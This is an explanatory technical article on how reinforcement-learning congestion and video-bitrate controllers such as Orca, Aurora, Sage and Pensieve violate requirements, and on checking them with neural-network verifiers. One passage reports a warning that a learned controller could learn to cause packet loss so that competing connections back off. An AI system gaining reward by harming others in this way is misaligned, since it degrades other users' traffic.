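# Specification violations and robustness failures in learned congestion and video bitrate controllers

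## How learned controllers work and what counts as a failure

Computers that share a network use software called a congestion controller to adjust how fast they send data, because an overloaded link delays packets and eventually drops them. Video players have a related task called adaptive bitrate selection, which means choosing the quality of the next piece of video every few seconds. Engineers wrote the rules for both tasks by hand for decades. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained controllers with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. A learned controller is usually a small neural network that maps recent network measurements to the next sending rate or bitrate. Learned controllers often do better on average than hand-written ones, but they also violate simple requirements, such as that a sender should not slow down while the link is clear.

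Orca, a learned congestion controller from 2020, violated that requirement in a test by Yang, Saxena and colleagues in *C3* (2024). The test replayed a synthetic trace of a link's changing bandwidth. About 17 seconds in, the round-trip time (from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement) was near its minimum, so hardly any data was waiting in a queue. TCP Cubic, the hand-written algorithm that Orca runs on top of, raised the congestion window (the amount of unacknowledged data a sender may have in flight) above 100 packets, but Orca's neural network kept reducing it to below 50. The sending rate dropped and did not recover.

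On another synthetic trace, Orca used most of the available bandwidth until Yang and colleagues added random noise of at most 5% to the measured delay. Shortly before second 11.4, the measured delay was short even with the noise. On similar input, Orca without noise opened its window, while Orca with noise kept its window small and left much of the link idle. Real networks produce such measurement errors all the time, for example when the receiver holds back acknowledgements or the return path is congested. Yang and colleagues built these traces by hand, trained the Orca model themselves and were proposing a replacement for it. The two cases show that the failures exist, but not how common they are.

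### What the controllers have to do

A sender that transmits too fast fills the buffer of some router along the way. Its packets then spend time waiting there (the queueing delay), and once the buffer is full the router discards the excess. Sending too slowly wastes capacity. Choosing the right rate is hard because the sender has little information. It typically has no direct information about the link's bandwidth, the size of the buffer or the number of competing senders (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2019, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*). It has only the acknowledgements, their timing and the gaps among them.

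Cubic, the default congestion controller in Linux, treats every lost packet as a sign of congestion and cuts its sending rate, but wireless links also lose packets for other reasons. In tests by Jay and colleagues on a 30 Mbps link that dropped 1% of packets at random, Cubic left much of the capacity unused, while their learned controller kept utilisation high. Results like this are the reason to learn control rules instead of writing them by hand. In *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, a Best Current Practice document for the Internet, Duke and Fairhurst ask that new algorithms work efficiently and do no harm to existing traffic.

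A video server stores each video as a series of segments a few seconds long, with every segment available at several quality levels. The player downloads segments ahead of time into a playback buffer, and playback stalls if a download takes longer than the video left in the buffer. Viewers want a high bitrate, no stalls and no constant switching of quality, but these aims conflict, as Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) describe in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*. They also stress that the effects of a choice can be delayed, since one large segment can drain the buffer and force low quality or a stall several segments later.

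Reinforcement learning suits problems where actions have delayed consequences. At each step the controller receives a description of the situation, called the state, and outputs an action. The training program then returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the function from states to actions, called the policy, to raise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for somewhat less. When Jay and colleagues set γ to zero, they got no useful congestion controller, because sending too fast earns reward immediately and the buffer fills only later. Problems arise because the designers choose the inputs, the possible actions and the reward, but don't specify what the controller must do in a particular state.

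### Four controllers

Aurora, which Jay and colleagues built, divides time into short intervals and keeps the sending rate constant within each. Its inputs are three statistics for each of the last several intervals: how steeply latency is rising or falling, the ratio of the current latency to the lowest that the connection has had so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. They chose relative quantities so that one network could serve fast and slow links alike. The output is a number *a*, which changes the previous rate *x*:

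new rate = *x* · (1 + α*a*) if *a* ≥ 0

new rate = *x* / (1 − α*a*) if *a* < 0, with α = 0.025

An output of 1 thus raises the rate by 2.5%, and an output of −1 in the next interval undoes the change. Doubling the rate takes about 28 consecutive intervals with an output of 1. The reward is 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. At these weights, one extra packet per second raises the reward as much as 10 milliseconds of added latency, or half a percentage point of added loss, lowers it.

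Orca leaves the moment-to-moment work to Cubic and corrects it at longer intervals. Its network receives, as Yang and colleagues describe it, the average throughput, the loss rate, the average queueing delay, the number of acknowledgements, the time since the last report and a smoothed round-trip time. It outputs a number *a* between −1 and 1, and then

window = 2^(2*a*) × Cubic's window

The factor runs from 1/4 to 4, and *a* = 0 leaves Cubic's choice unchanged. In the failure at second 17, Cubic's window was more than 100 packets but the connection's was fewer than 50, so *a* must have been below −0.5. Orca's reward subtracts a loss penalty from throughput, divides the result by delay, and scales it by the best throughput and the lowest delay observed. Delays up to a set multiple of the minimum count as the minimum. A sender that uses half of a clear link without losses therefore receives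 about half of the maximum reward. This means the failure occurred even though the reward penalises what Orca did on that trace.

*Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control* (Yen, Abbasloo and Chao, 2023) presents Sage, a controller that learns offline from a stored dataset of existing algorithms at work. Sage does not try out its own actions on a network during training. The dataset holds the situations that the existing algorithms got into, so it may lack those that only Sage's own decisions would lead to. According to *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki), Sage makes a decision every 10 milliseconds from 69 inputs. Most of these are averages, minima and maxima of round-trip time, delivery rate, loss and data in flight over short, medium and long windows; one is Sage's previous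 action. The output is continuous and makes the sender more or less aggressive. The reward combines throughput, latency and loss.

Pensieve, by Mao and colleagues, selects video bitrates. Its inputs are the throughput and download time of each of the last eight segments, the size of the next segment at every available quality, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of segments left and the last bitrate chosen. It outputs a probability for each possible bitrate. The test video had six bitrates: 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 and 4300 kbps. Mao and colleagues trained Pensieve in a simulator that runs through 100 hours of downloads in ten minutes. In their experiments, its average score was 12 to 25% higher than that of the best earlier method.

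### Pensieve's reward in numbers

Mao and colleagues tried several scoring formulas. The simplest gives each segment

reward = *R* − 4.3 × *T* − |*R* − *R*ₚᵣₑᵥ|

where *R* is the segment's bitrate in Mbps, *T* the length of the stall in seconds and *R*ₚᵣₑᵥ the previous bitrate. One second of stall costs as much as the highest bitrate earns on one segment.

Suppose the link delivers a steady 1 Mbps, the buffer holds 8 seconds of video and the last segment came at 0.75 Mbps. A 4-second segment at 4.3 Mbps contains 17.2 megabits and takes 17.2 seconds to arrive. The buffer covers 8 of those, so the picture freezes for 9.2 seconds, and the reward is 4.3 − 39.56 − 3.55 = −38.81. At 0.75 Mbps the segment arrives in 3 seconds without a stall or a change of quality, and the reward is 0.75. The full set of choices looks like this:

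| Bitrate (Mbps) | Download time (s) | Stall (s) | Reward | Buffer afterwards (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.15 | 10.8 |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.75 | 9.0 |
| 1.20 | 4.8 | 0 | 0.75 | 7.2 |
| 1.85 | 7.4 | 0 | 0.75 | 4.6 |
| 2.85 | 11.4 | 3.4 | −13.87 | 4.0 |
| 4.30 | 17.2 | 9.2 | −38.81 | 4.0 |

Three choices give the same immediate reward. A step up in quality adds nothing on the segment where it happens, because the penalty for the change cancels the gain. The benefit comes with the next segment, if the player can hold the new level. At 1.85 Mbps it cannot, because the buffer is down to 4.6 seconds and the next segment at that bitrate again takes 7.4 seconds to download, so playback stalls for 2.8 seconds. A controller has to learn this from the discounted sum of later rewards, since the immediate reward does not reflect it.

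The single choice of 4.3 Mbps in the bottom row can make the total score for a whole viewing session negative. The test video had 48 segments, and if the other 47 each score 0.75, their total of 35.25 does not make up for that choice.

### Four kinds of failure

Some failures are actions that are wrong for the state in which the controller takes them. Yang and colleagues require that Orca not shrink its window if the normalised queueing delay has stayed between 0 and 0.25 over the last several measurements, and not grow it if the delay has stayed between 0.75 and 1. A single input and its output are enough to prove a violation. Orca's cuts at second 17, when the delay is close to its minimum, are failures of this type. A bitrate controller would fail in a similar way if it requested 4.3 Mbps in the situation shown in the table.

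A controller can always obey such a rule and still be useless. "Must not shrink" allows a window of ten packets to stay at ten packets for an hour on an empty link. The controller fails because it never makes a required increase. Each decision is permissible on its own, so detecting this failure requires following the loop in which a decision changes the network, the network changes the next measurement, and that measurement feeds the next decision. Orca's trace also contains this failure. Its window did not grow back; if it had, a single needless cut would have done little harm.

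Detecting oversensitivity to noise requires comparing a controller's outputs on two nearly identical inputs. Yang and colleagues tested Orca against the requirement that an error of up to 5% in the observed state change its window by no more than 1%. With noise on the queueing delay, they could prove that Orca met this requirement for the entire range of errors at fewer than 5% of its decision steps. Their method of proof overestimates how far the output can move, so Orca may also meet the requirement at some of the remaining steps. But the measured effects were large too, with noise cutting Orca's use of the link by up to 18%. On some traces noise improved Orca's performance, but this still means that the outcome depended on random measurement errors.

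The remaining kind of failure is a large, avoidable loss of performance over a whole run, which may occur even when no single action looks wrong. For example, Hè and colleagues tested Sage on a link whose bandwidth fell from 150 Mbps to 5 Mbps and later recovered. After the longest 5 Mbps spell, BBR, a hand-written algorithm that uses estimates of bandwidth and delay, reached a window of over 1,000 packets within 0.95 seconds of the bandwidth returning. Sage took 1.85 seconds to exceed 100 packets.

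Any controller will perform poorly on a link that is nearly dead, so this kind of failure has to be judged against what some other controller achieved under the same conditions. The choice of reference matters. For Sage, Hè and colleagues use whichever of Cubic, BBR and NewReno (an older hand-written algorithm) did best on the trace, and an operator could have run any of the three. For Pensieve, they search through sequences of bitrates with the bandwidth of the next few segments already known. No real player has that knowledge, so part of a gap measured this way may be unavoidable.

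### Why a high average reward rules out none of them

An average weights each situation by how often it occurs, so a severe failure may barely change it if the failure is rare. Suppose a bitrate controller scores 0.75 on every segment, except that once in 10,000 segments it makes the 4.3 Mbps choice from the table and the picture freezes for nine seconds. Its average drops from 0.75 to about 0.746, or half a percent. The smallest improvement that Mao and colleagues reported for Pensieve was 12%, so a loss of this size would be hard to notice.

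The average leaves out situations that never came up in training or testing. Mao and colleagues used only traces whose throughput stayed above 0.2 Mbps, so their results do not cover slower links. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora in a simulation with latencies of 50 to 500 milliseconds. It performed well at bandwidths more than twenty times higher than any in training, but badly at a latency of 1 millisecond, where ordinary packet processing added noise about as large as the latency itself. The simulator had no such noise. Yang and colleagues describe a set-up in which each training link had a constant bandwidth, whereas the traces on which Orca failed had many sudden changes.

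Yang and colleagues conclude that Orca would not have misbehaved if it had seen these inputs during training, because a poor reward would have corrected it. That is plausible for the two traces, but they did not test it, and another of their results casts doubt on training with such inputs as a general remedy. As Orca trained, its reward rose as intended, but a score for how nearly its outputs satisfied the two-part rule on delay fell. (The score relies on the same overestimated output ranges as the proofs, which could explain some of the decline.) More training on the reward therefore does not necessarily bring a controller closer to satisfying the rule, which is why Yang and colleagues add the score to the reward.

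The reward may also lack any term for the requirement. None of the four rewards above compares the outputs for neighbouring inputs, so a policy that does well on the training links isn't penalised if its output changes sharply between them. Aurora's reward also has no term for other senders, and Aurora trained alone on its simulated links. Jay and colleagues warn that a controller trained alongside ordinary TCP connections might learn to cause occasional packet loss so that the others back off and free up capacity. This would raise its average reward while harming existing traffic.

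A controller's average performance on one set of traces does not show how much better it could have done on another. Hè and colleagues found that Sage fell short of the best reference by 1.66% on average on ordinary traces, and by 63.84% on traces they had found by searching for bad outcomes. Because of that selection, the second figure does not predict performance on a typical connection, but an operator who had only the first would have no reason to suspect that such a large shortfall was possible.

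## Checking one decision with a solver

Replaying traces tests a controller only on the inputs in those traces. But a trained neural network is a fixed formula made of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, so a program called a verifier can check a requirement against all the inputs in a range at once. The verifier proves that the requirement holds for all of them, finds an input that violates it, or stops without an answer.

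### From a requirement to a query

A verifier takes a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. It searches for an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) are both true. Q is the negation of the requirement, so any such x is a violation. If the verifier finds one, it returns "satisfiable" with x as the counterexample. "Unsatisfiable" means that no such x exists, which proves the requirement for all inputs that meet P, even if there are infinitely many.

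Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, put requirements for Pensieve into this form. One of them concerns a viewer on a very slow link. If the buffer holds less than 4 seconds of video, and the recent segments came at the lowest bitrate and still took more than 4 seconds each to download, then Pensieve should request the lowest bitrate again. P sets the last bitrate to 300 kbps, the buffer to between 0 and 4 seconds and the download times to more than 4 seconds. The network has six output values, o₁ to o₆, one for each bitrate, and the largest marks the preferred choice. The engineer wants o₁ to be the largest, so Q is

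o₂ > o₁ or o₃ > o₁ or o₄ > o₁ or o₅ > o₁ or o₆ > o₁

These conditions are all linear inequalities, which solvers have handled well for decades. The difficulty lies in the network between them.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, explain the procedure on a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each and one output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the output must be positive for every input. P then imposes no restriction, and Q is "the output is at most 0".

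The input (1, 1) gives:

first layer: ReLU(1 + 2·1 + 1) = 4 and ReLU(−5·1 + 1 + 2) = ReLU(−2) = 0

second layer: ReLU(−2·4 + 1) = ReLU(−7) = 0 and ReLU(3·4 − 3) = 9

output: −2·9 = −18

The query is satisfiable, so the requirement is false. Anyone can check this counterexample by doing a few additions. Finding a counterexample or showing that none exists is harder, because nobody can try every input.

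The problem is solvable because a ReLU unit has only two phases. It is either active, and passes its sum on unchanged, or inactive, and outputs zero. Once the phase of every unit is fixed, the network becomes a linear formula. At (1, 1), the first unit of layer one and the second unit of layer two are active, and the other two are inactive. For any inputs *a* and *b* with the same phases, the active unit in layer two outputs 3(*a* + 2*b* + 1) − 3 = 3*a* + 6*b*, and the network outputs −6*a* − 12*b*. This unit is active only where 3*a* + 6*b* is at least 0, so the network's output there is never positive, and every input with these phases violates the requirement. With four units, there are at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations of phases to check.

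### Case splitting and integer programming

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how Marabou works through these cases. The solver picks a ReLU unit and considers its active and inactive phases separately. Each choice turns the unit into a linear constraint. If the constraints collected so far contradict one another, Marabou drops the case and goes back to the last open choice.

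Marabou has two ways to avoid checking every case. After each split, it recomputes the range of values that the remaining units can take, which often settles their phases too. It also keeps a candidate solution and measures the candidate's total violation of the ReLU rules. If this total reaches zero, the candidate is a counterexample. Until then, Marabou splits next on the unit it estimates has the largest effect on the total.

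Mixed-integer programming leaves the search to a general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi or CPLEX. For each ReLU unit with weighted sum *t*, the encoding introduces two numbers *y* and *s*, neither of them negative, and a switch *z* that is 0 or 1:

*y* − *s* = *t*

if *z* = 1 then *s* = 0; if *z* = 0 then *y* = 0

Here *y* is the unit's output and *s* is the size of the sum's negative part. The toy unit with the sum −2 gets *z* = 0, *y* = 0 and *s* = 2. The optimiser first lets the switches take fractional values, which leaves a linear problem. If even this easier problem has no solution, the query is unsatisfiable. Otherwise the optimiser sets one switch to 0 and then to 1, and repeats the process on each of the two resulting problems.

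The solver's running time depends largely on the number of switches. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) therefore compute ranges for all units before calling Gurobi, and leave out the switch for any unit that can only be in one phase.

### Bound propagation

The simplest way to compute such ranges is interval arithmetic. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(2*x* − 3*y* + 1), with *x* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2*x* lies in [0.8, 1.2] and −3*y* in [−0.9, −0.3]. Adding the two ranges and the constant gives [0.9, 1.9]. ReLU leaves this range unchanged because it contains no negative numbers. The calculation covers all combinations of *x* and *y*, and it proves, for example, that the output never exceeds 2. It also shows that the unit is always active, so Marabou doesn't need to split on it and Gurobi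 doesn't need a switch for it.

The bounds in this example are exact (*x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.1 do give 1.9). In a larger network they usually aren't, because an input reaches the output along several paths, and interval arithmetic treats those paths as if they could vary independently. For example, ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) is always 0, but when *x* is between 0 and 1, each term lies in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic puts the difference in [−1, 1]. These bounds can't prove that the output stays between −0.5 and 0.5, even though it does, so a failed proof doesn't mean that a violation exists.

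Splitting the input range gives tighter bounds. For *x* in [0, 0.5] and for *x* in [0.5, 1], the same arithmetic gives [−0.5, 0.5], which is enough for this requirement. Splitting could never prove that the output is exactly 0, because *n* equal pieces still leave a range of [−1/*n*, 1/*n*].

Alpha-Beta-CROWN, a verifier that combines bound propagation with branching, starts from tighter bounds because it carries linear expressions in the inputs through the network instead of plain numbers. For *x* between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is *x*, and *x* − *x* cancels. If *x* can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the unit may be active or inactive, so the verifier encloses the ReLU curve between two straight lines. The upper line is (*x* + 1)/2, which is 0.5 too high at *x* = 0. Alpha-Beta-CROWN adjusts the lower line to get the best final bound, and it branches where the bounds are still too loose. Splitting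 at *x* = 0, for instance, removes the error because the unit is inactive on one side and active on the other.

The program discards each part where the bounds prove the requirement holds and splits the others further. It can split on a unit's phase or an input's range. Zangooei and colleagues found that splitting the inputs worked better for their queries about network controllers. These controllers have few inputs compared with an image classifier; Pensieve has 25.

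### Cost and reliability

In the worst case, the work doubles with every additional ReLU unit. Eliyahu and colleagues count 48 units in Aurora and 384 in Pensieve. Aurora's 48 units allow about 280 trillion combinations of phases. Most of these are impossible within a given range of inputs, and good bounds rule them out early, so real queries on these networks often finish in seconds or minutes. When a query doesn't finish, the solver has neither proved the property nor found a violation. Zangooei and colleagues stop any query that reaches 600 seconds and record it as unknown.

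Verifiers also have bugs. A wrong "unsatisfiable" is much harder to detect than a wrong counterexample, which can be checked by running the network on it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest whose rules account for this. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. When two tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to produce a valid counterexample. Two of the benchmarks existed only to catch faulty verifiers. In one, SoundnessBench, every requirement is false, but common search methods have difficulty finding the violations, so a tool that reports a proof very likely has a bug.

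As a different safeguard, Marabou can write out its proof in a form that a separate, simpler program checks. Wu and colleagues report such certificates for 113 of 180 test queries about an aircraft collision-avoidance system. This option does not yet work with all of Marabou's features.

### First results on Pensieve and Custard

Kazak and colleagues built Verily, a tool based on an early version of Marabou, and ran it on a laptop. As far as they knew, they were the first to apply formal verification to deep reinforcement learning. Besides the slow-link requirement, they checked how Pensieve's published model behaves on a fast link. Pensieve should request the highest bitrate again when only one segment is left, the buffer is quite full, and every recent segment was downloaded at the highest bitrate in under 4 seconds.

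The network violated both requirements. In 55 of the counterexamples on the fast link, it chose the lowest bitrate. Under the reward formula from the previous section, that choice earns 0.3 − 4.0 = −3.7 points on a segment where the right one earns 4.3. The viewer would notice only a few seconds of poor picture at the end of the video. A wrong choice is worse on the slow link, because the buffer is nearly empty and a larger segment prolongs the stall.

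Kazak and colleagues had to work around a limit of their solver, Marabou, which could not express a product of two unknowns. Pensieve receives the throughput and download time of each past segment, and on a real link their product equals the segment's size. If a 17.2-megabit segment took 2 seconds to arrive, the throughput must have been 8.6 Mbps. Without this constraint, Marabou might have returned a spurious counterexample in which that segment took 2 seconds at 1 Mbps, which the solver's model permits but no real network can produce.

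They ran 160 queries for each requirement. Each query fixed the download times and limited the throughputs to values that were realistic for those times. A query took 40 seconds on average, and each requirement took about 100 minutes. This was enough to find violations, but it could not have proved that a requirement held, because even 160 "unsatisfiable" answers would have left all other download times unchecked.

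Custard, an earlier congestion controller by the group that built Aurora, did better. The test was whether it could get stuck far below the capacity of a link that it has to itself. Verily searched for a state in which the sending rate has been constant, all packets arrive at the rate at which Custard sends them, latency is constant, nothing is lost and the neural network outputs "no change". On a link with spare capacity, Custard would stay in such a state because its measurements, and therefore its decisions, would stay the same. Verily proved in about a minute that no such state exists for rates up to 10⁹ Mbps and latencies up to 100 milliseconds. It also found none when the sending and receiving rates could differ slightly.

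This rules out only a standstill. A controller that always lowered its rate on a clear link would pass the same query, since its output would never be "no change". To rule out this behavior, the engineer must also check for decreases and follow the controller over several decisions, which takes larger queries.

### Proofs about individual Pensieve decisions

In *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (2021), Dethise, Canini and Narodytska translated Pensieve's trained network, which has roughly 110,000 parameters, into a mixed-integer program for CPLEX. They added known facts about the inputs, for example that the last bitrate is one of six values and that the buffer has a maximum size. These facts rule out impossible counterexamples and speed up the search.

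Some of their queries concerned how wrong the inputs must be before Pensieve changes its decision. They considered two situations. In one, throughput had been constant and the buffer was at its average level. The other was a moment from the test data at which Pensieve gave several bitrates a high probability. They let each of the chosen inputs deviate by up to a fraction ε of its full range, and repeated the query to find the smallest ε that changes the preferred bitrate:

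| Inputs that may deviate | Smallest ε, steady case | Time (s) | Smallest ε, uncertain case | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.081 | 21 | 0.042 | 16 |
| Throughputs and download times | 0.200 | 551 | 0.062 | 32 |
| Throughputs only | 0.288 | 135 | 0.085 | 73 |
| Buffer level only | 0.335 | 114 | 0.140 | 73 |

In the steady case, no combination of errors below about 8% of each input's range can change the decision. No amount of random testing could establish that. The smaller values in the uncertain case are partly unavoidable because a controller that picks from six bitrates must switch somewhere, and a small error near the switching point is enough to change its choice. The figures hold only for these two situations. To cover others, an engineer would have to repeat the analysis at each point or state the property over whole ranges.

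Dethise and colleagues then let some inputs take any value, as if the measurement had failed. Either arbitrary throughputs or an arbitrary previous bitrate could change the decision in both situations, but the solver proved that arbitrary sizes for the next segment could not. Pensieve would choose the same bitrate even if the 750 kbps version of that segment were as large as the 4300 kbps version. This is a weakness because large segments drain the buffer. Most of these checks took 7 to 8 seconds, but one, on the download times in the steady case, ended after an hour without an answer.

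Earlier studies observed that Pensieve rarely picks 1200 kbps, but they used a limited set of traces, so the right conditions might not have come up. Dethise and colleagues set up conditions that should favour this bitrate, with a constant throughput of 1200 kbps, 1200 kbps as the previous choice and a moderate buffer, and found no input for which it was the most probable. They then relaxed the conditions as far as they could and found that the result holds whenever the last four throughput measurements are 1200 kbps, whatever the other inputs. This is certain for the trained network, but retraining might well change it.

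They also used the solver to draw maps of Pensieve's decisions. Each map varies only throughput and buffer level, holding the other inputs fixed. Each feasible combination of ReLU phases gives one area of the map, in which the network is linear. Between the areas where Pensieve chooses 300 kbps and 750 kbps, the maps show a band where it keeps whichever of the two it chose last, which is desirable because it avoids constant switching. An engineer can learn this from the map without having thought of a requirement beforehand.

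### The verified network and the deployed controller

A proof applies only to the network given to the solver, which often differs from the controller an operator would run. Custard used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a smooth S-shaped function, where the solver needed ReLU. Kazak and colleagues therefore trained and verified a new network with ReLU units, so their proof that Custard cannot get stuck applies only to this replacement. Eliyahu and colleagues also trained a ReLU replacement for Aurora and verified that. Both replacements earned rewards similar to the originals', but this is weak evidence that they obey the same rules, since an average can hide rare failures.

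Newer verifiers have made this substitution largely unnecessary. Marabou 2.0 has a mode that handles tanh by refining a linear approximation of the curve until it is precise enough. Alpha-Beta-CROWN, which came first in the 2025 competition, also supports tanh. But people still simplify networks to make them verifiable. One benchmark in that competition contains six networks for adaptive bitrate selection. According to Kaulen and colleagues, its designers tailored the networks and requirements to the contest because the original applications had structures that are hard to verify.

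The proofs also differ from the published version of Pensieve in how they choose a bitrate. Pensieve draws each bitrate at random, according to the probabilities that its network outputs, while the proofs treat the most probable bitrate as the decision. Zangooei and colleagues justify this by saying that operators commonly switch off the random draw after training, since its main purpose is to let the controller explore. The proofs apply if operators do this. Otherwise, the most probable of the six bitrates may have a probability only slightly above one in six, and the controller may choose a different one most of the time. For example, the 1200 kbps result means that with the draw switched off, Pensieve would never stream at 1200 kbps on a link that steadily delivers exactly that rate, although it sometimes does with the draw on.

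A stricter query can narrow this gap by checking whether each other bitrate is at most 1% as likely as the lowest. The ratio between the probabilities of two bitrates depends only on the difference between their output values, so this condition means that o₁ exceeds each of the other outputs by at least ln 100, or about 4.6. This is still a set of linear inequalities. A proof would limit the chance of a wrong choice to less than 5% per decision, which may still be too high for a player that makes hundreds of decisions in an evening.

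Code outside the network can also change what a solver's result means for the whole controller. Kazak and colleagues warn that some of the systems they tested include checks that override the network when its output looks unreasonable, and that their queries left these checks out. A counterexample may therefore be harmless in the full system. A property proved for the network can also fail to carry over to the controller. Orca, for example, multiplies Cubic's window by 2^(2*a*), where *a* is the network's output. Suppose a verifier proves that *a* is never negative when the queue is short, and an engineer concludes that Orca won't shrink its window in that case. If Cubic cuts its own window from 100 packets to 70 because of a random loss, and *a* goes from 0 to 0.1, the connection's window still falls from 100 packets to about 80. The query has to include Cubic's window and the multiplication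 to check the engineer's conclusion. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest adding override rules to the query as constraints too.

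## Checking whole ranges of network conditions

Many of the proofs in the previous section apply only near a situation that an engineer picked. In one such situation, Dethise and colleagues proved that Pensieve keeps its decision as long as no input is off by more than about 8% of its range. That proof covers a band of about 16% of the range for each of the 25 inputs, which is 0.16²⁵, or roughly 10⁻²⁰, of the possible input combinations. A million such proofs would still cover only 10⁻¹⁴ of them. Real networks never produce most of these combinations, but an engineer can't hope to cover the rest by picking more situations.

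An engineer who picks points must also know the right decision at each one. This is easy when the link has almost no capacity, but hard in almost any other condition. In the worked example for Pensieve's reward, three of the six bitrates earned the same reward on the next segment, and the best choice depended on what came later. Zangooei and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning doesn't come with labelled correct answers.

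Their framework, diffRL, avoids both problems by comparing a controller's decisions under slightly different conditions. An engineer may not know whether 1200 or 1850 kbps is right at some throughput, but does know that a slightly higher throughput shouldn't make the player drop to 300 kbps. An engineer can state this requirement without knowing the correct bitrate, and it can apply to every state in a range at once.

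Dethise and colleagues left most of the inputs free when they proved that Pensieve never prefers 1200 kbps on a steady 1200 kbps link, so Zangooei and colleagues understate some earlier work when they describe it as limited to fixed inputs and fixed actions. Dethise and colleagues did have to specify the action in advance, whereas in diffRL both of the decisions being compared can vary with the input.

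### Two copies of the same network

diffRL gives the solver two copies of the controller's network with identical weights. The first copy receives a state *x*, whose entries can lie anywhere in the ranges that the engineer sets. The second receives *x* + *s*, where *s* is a small shift with limits of its own. If π(*x*) is the controller's decision in state *x*, every property has the form

*f*(π(*x*), π(*x* + *s*)) ≤ *d*, for all *x* in the range and all permitted *s*

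Here *f* measures how the decision changed, and *d* is the largest change the engineer tolerates. Any pair of *x* and *s* for which *f* exceeds *d* is a counterexample.

For a robustness property, every input may shift by up to ε in either direction, and *f*(*y*, *z*) = |*y* − *z*|. For a monotonicity property, only one kind of measurement shifts, and only in one direction, while the other inputs stay the same. If the decision should rise with that measurement, then *f*(*y*, *z*) = *y* − *z*, which is positive when the second copy's decision is lower. (The general definition by Zangooei and colleagues has *z* − *y*, which would penalise increases, but their explanation and their test of Aurora follow the order given here.)

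The same form can express other requirements. One example is that a congestion controller should slow down when loss and latency rise together. The second network could also be a different controller, such as a trusted baseline, and the solver would then search for states where the two disagree strongly. Zangooei and colleagues mention these options but tested only robustness and monotonicity.

### One query per forbidden pair

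A query that specifies Pensieve's bitrate needs only a few linear inequalities. Over a whole range of states, Pensieve may choose any of its six bitrates, and the choice among them isn't linear. Zangooei, Tahmasbi Arashloo and Boutaba (2023), in *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms*, encoded this choice in the query with a binary variable for each action. The specialised verifiers they considered didn't support such variables, so they used the Gurobi solver. Queries on a network with two hidden layers of 32 units took 0.87 seconds on average, but with larger layers the time rose to hours.

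diffRL instead lists every pair of decisions that would break the property and sends the solver a separate query for each. Take the pair in which the first copy chooses 4300 kbps and the second 300 kbps. With *o* for the outputs of the first copy and *p* for those of the second, the solver looks for an *x* and a permitted *s* such that

*o*₆ ≥ *o*₁, *o*₂, *o*₃, *o*₄, *o*₅ and *p*₁ ≥ *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄, *p*₅, *p*₆

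These are ten linear inequalities, which existing verifiers can handle. The property holds exactly when none of these queries has a solution, so the split involves no approximation.

The number of forbidden pairs depends on *d*. For Pensieve, Zangooei and colleagues set *d* = 3 and define a violation as a change of "more than *d*" bitrate levels. Read literally, this forbids three falls: from 4300 to 750 kbps, from 4300 to 300, and from 2850 to 300. But they list six pairs, including the falls of exactly three levels (4300 to 1200, 2850 to 750, and 1850 to 300), so they tested for changes of three or more levels. That requires 6 queries for each monotonicity property and 12 for robustness, where rises count as well as falls.

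The tolerance is generous enough that Pensieve could respond to a slightly higher throughput by dropping from 4300 to 1850 kbps and still pass. If another small rise in throughput then took the bitrate from 1850 to 750 kbps, the total fall would be four levels, although neither step would count as a violation. With no tolerance, no small rise could lower the bitrate, so a large rise couldn't either, because it is a series of small ones. A proof with these settings rules out sudden collapses, but Pensieve might still choose lower bitrates on faster links.

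### Pensieve during training

Zangooei and colleagues trained two versions of Pensieve, one with 103,174 parameters and one with 27,142. They checked whether a higher measured throughput or a fuller buffer could lower the bitrate, and whether small input errors could change it much. Each shifted input could change by at most 0.01 on the network's input scale. They ran the checks at six points in training, from the untrained network to 150,000 steps.

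They also varied how much of each input's range the solvers had to cover. At 60% coverage, every input stays in the middle 60% of its range, leaving out the lowest and highest fifths. The solvers answered most queries in time at 60 to 80% coverage, but many more queries timed out at 100%, especially those about robustness. A property remains unproven if even one of its queries goes unanswered.

In the larger network, violations of the throughput property were most common early in training, and the share of queries that the solvers proved then rose. (Yang and colleagues saw the opposite trend in Orca, for a different rule and with a different measure.) A few violations remained at the last checkpoints. Some queries that the solvers had proved at one checkpoint became violations at a later one. Further training changes the network's decisions everywhere, including where they were already right,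 so an engineer who retrains a controller has to repeat the proofs.

The two versions earned almost the same reward throughout training, but the verifier left about 45% fewer queries unanswered for the smaller one. Choosing the smaller network therefore makes verification much easier, but the smaller network doesn't necessarily behave better, since some of the additional answers may be violations.

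No solver was good enough alone. Marabou couldn't process Pensieve because the network first splits its inputs into groups, which Marabou doesn't support. Of the queries that Gurobi or Alpha-Beta-CROWN answered, about 60% for the larger network and about 35% for the smaller one were answered by only one of the two.

### A jump from 3 units to 29

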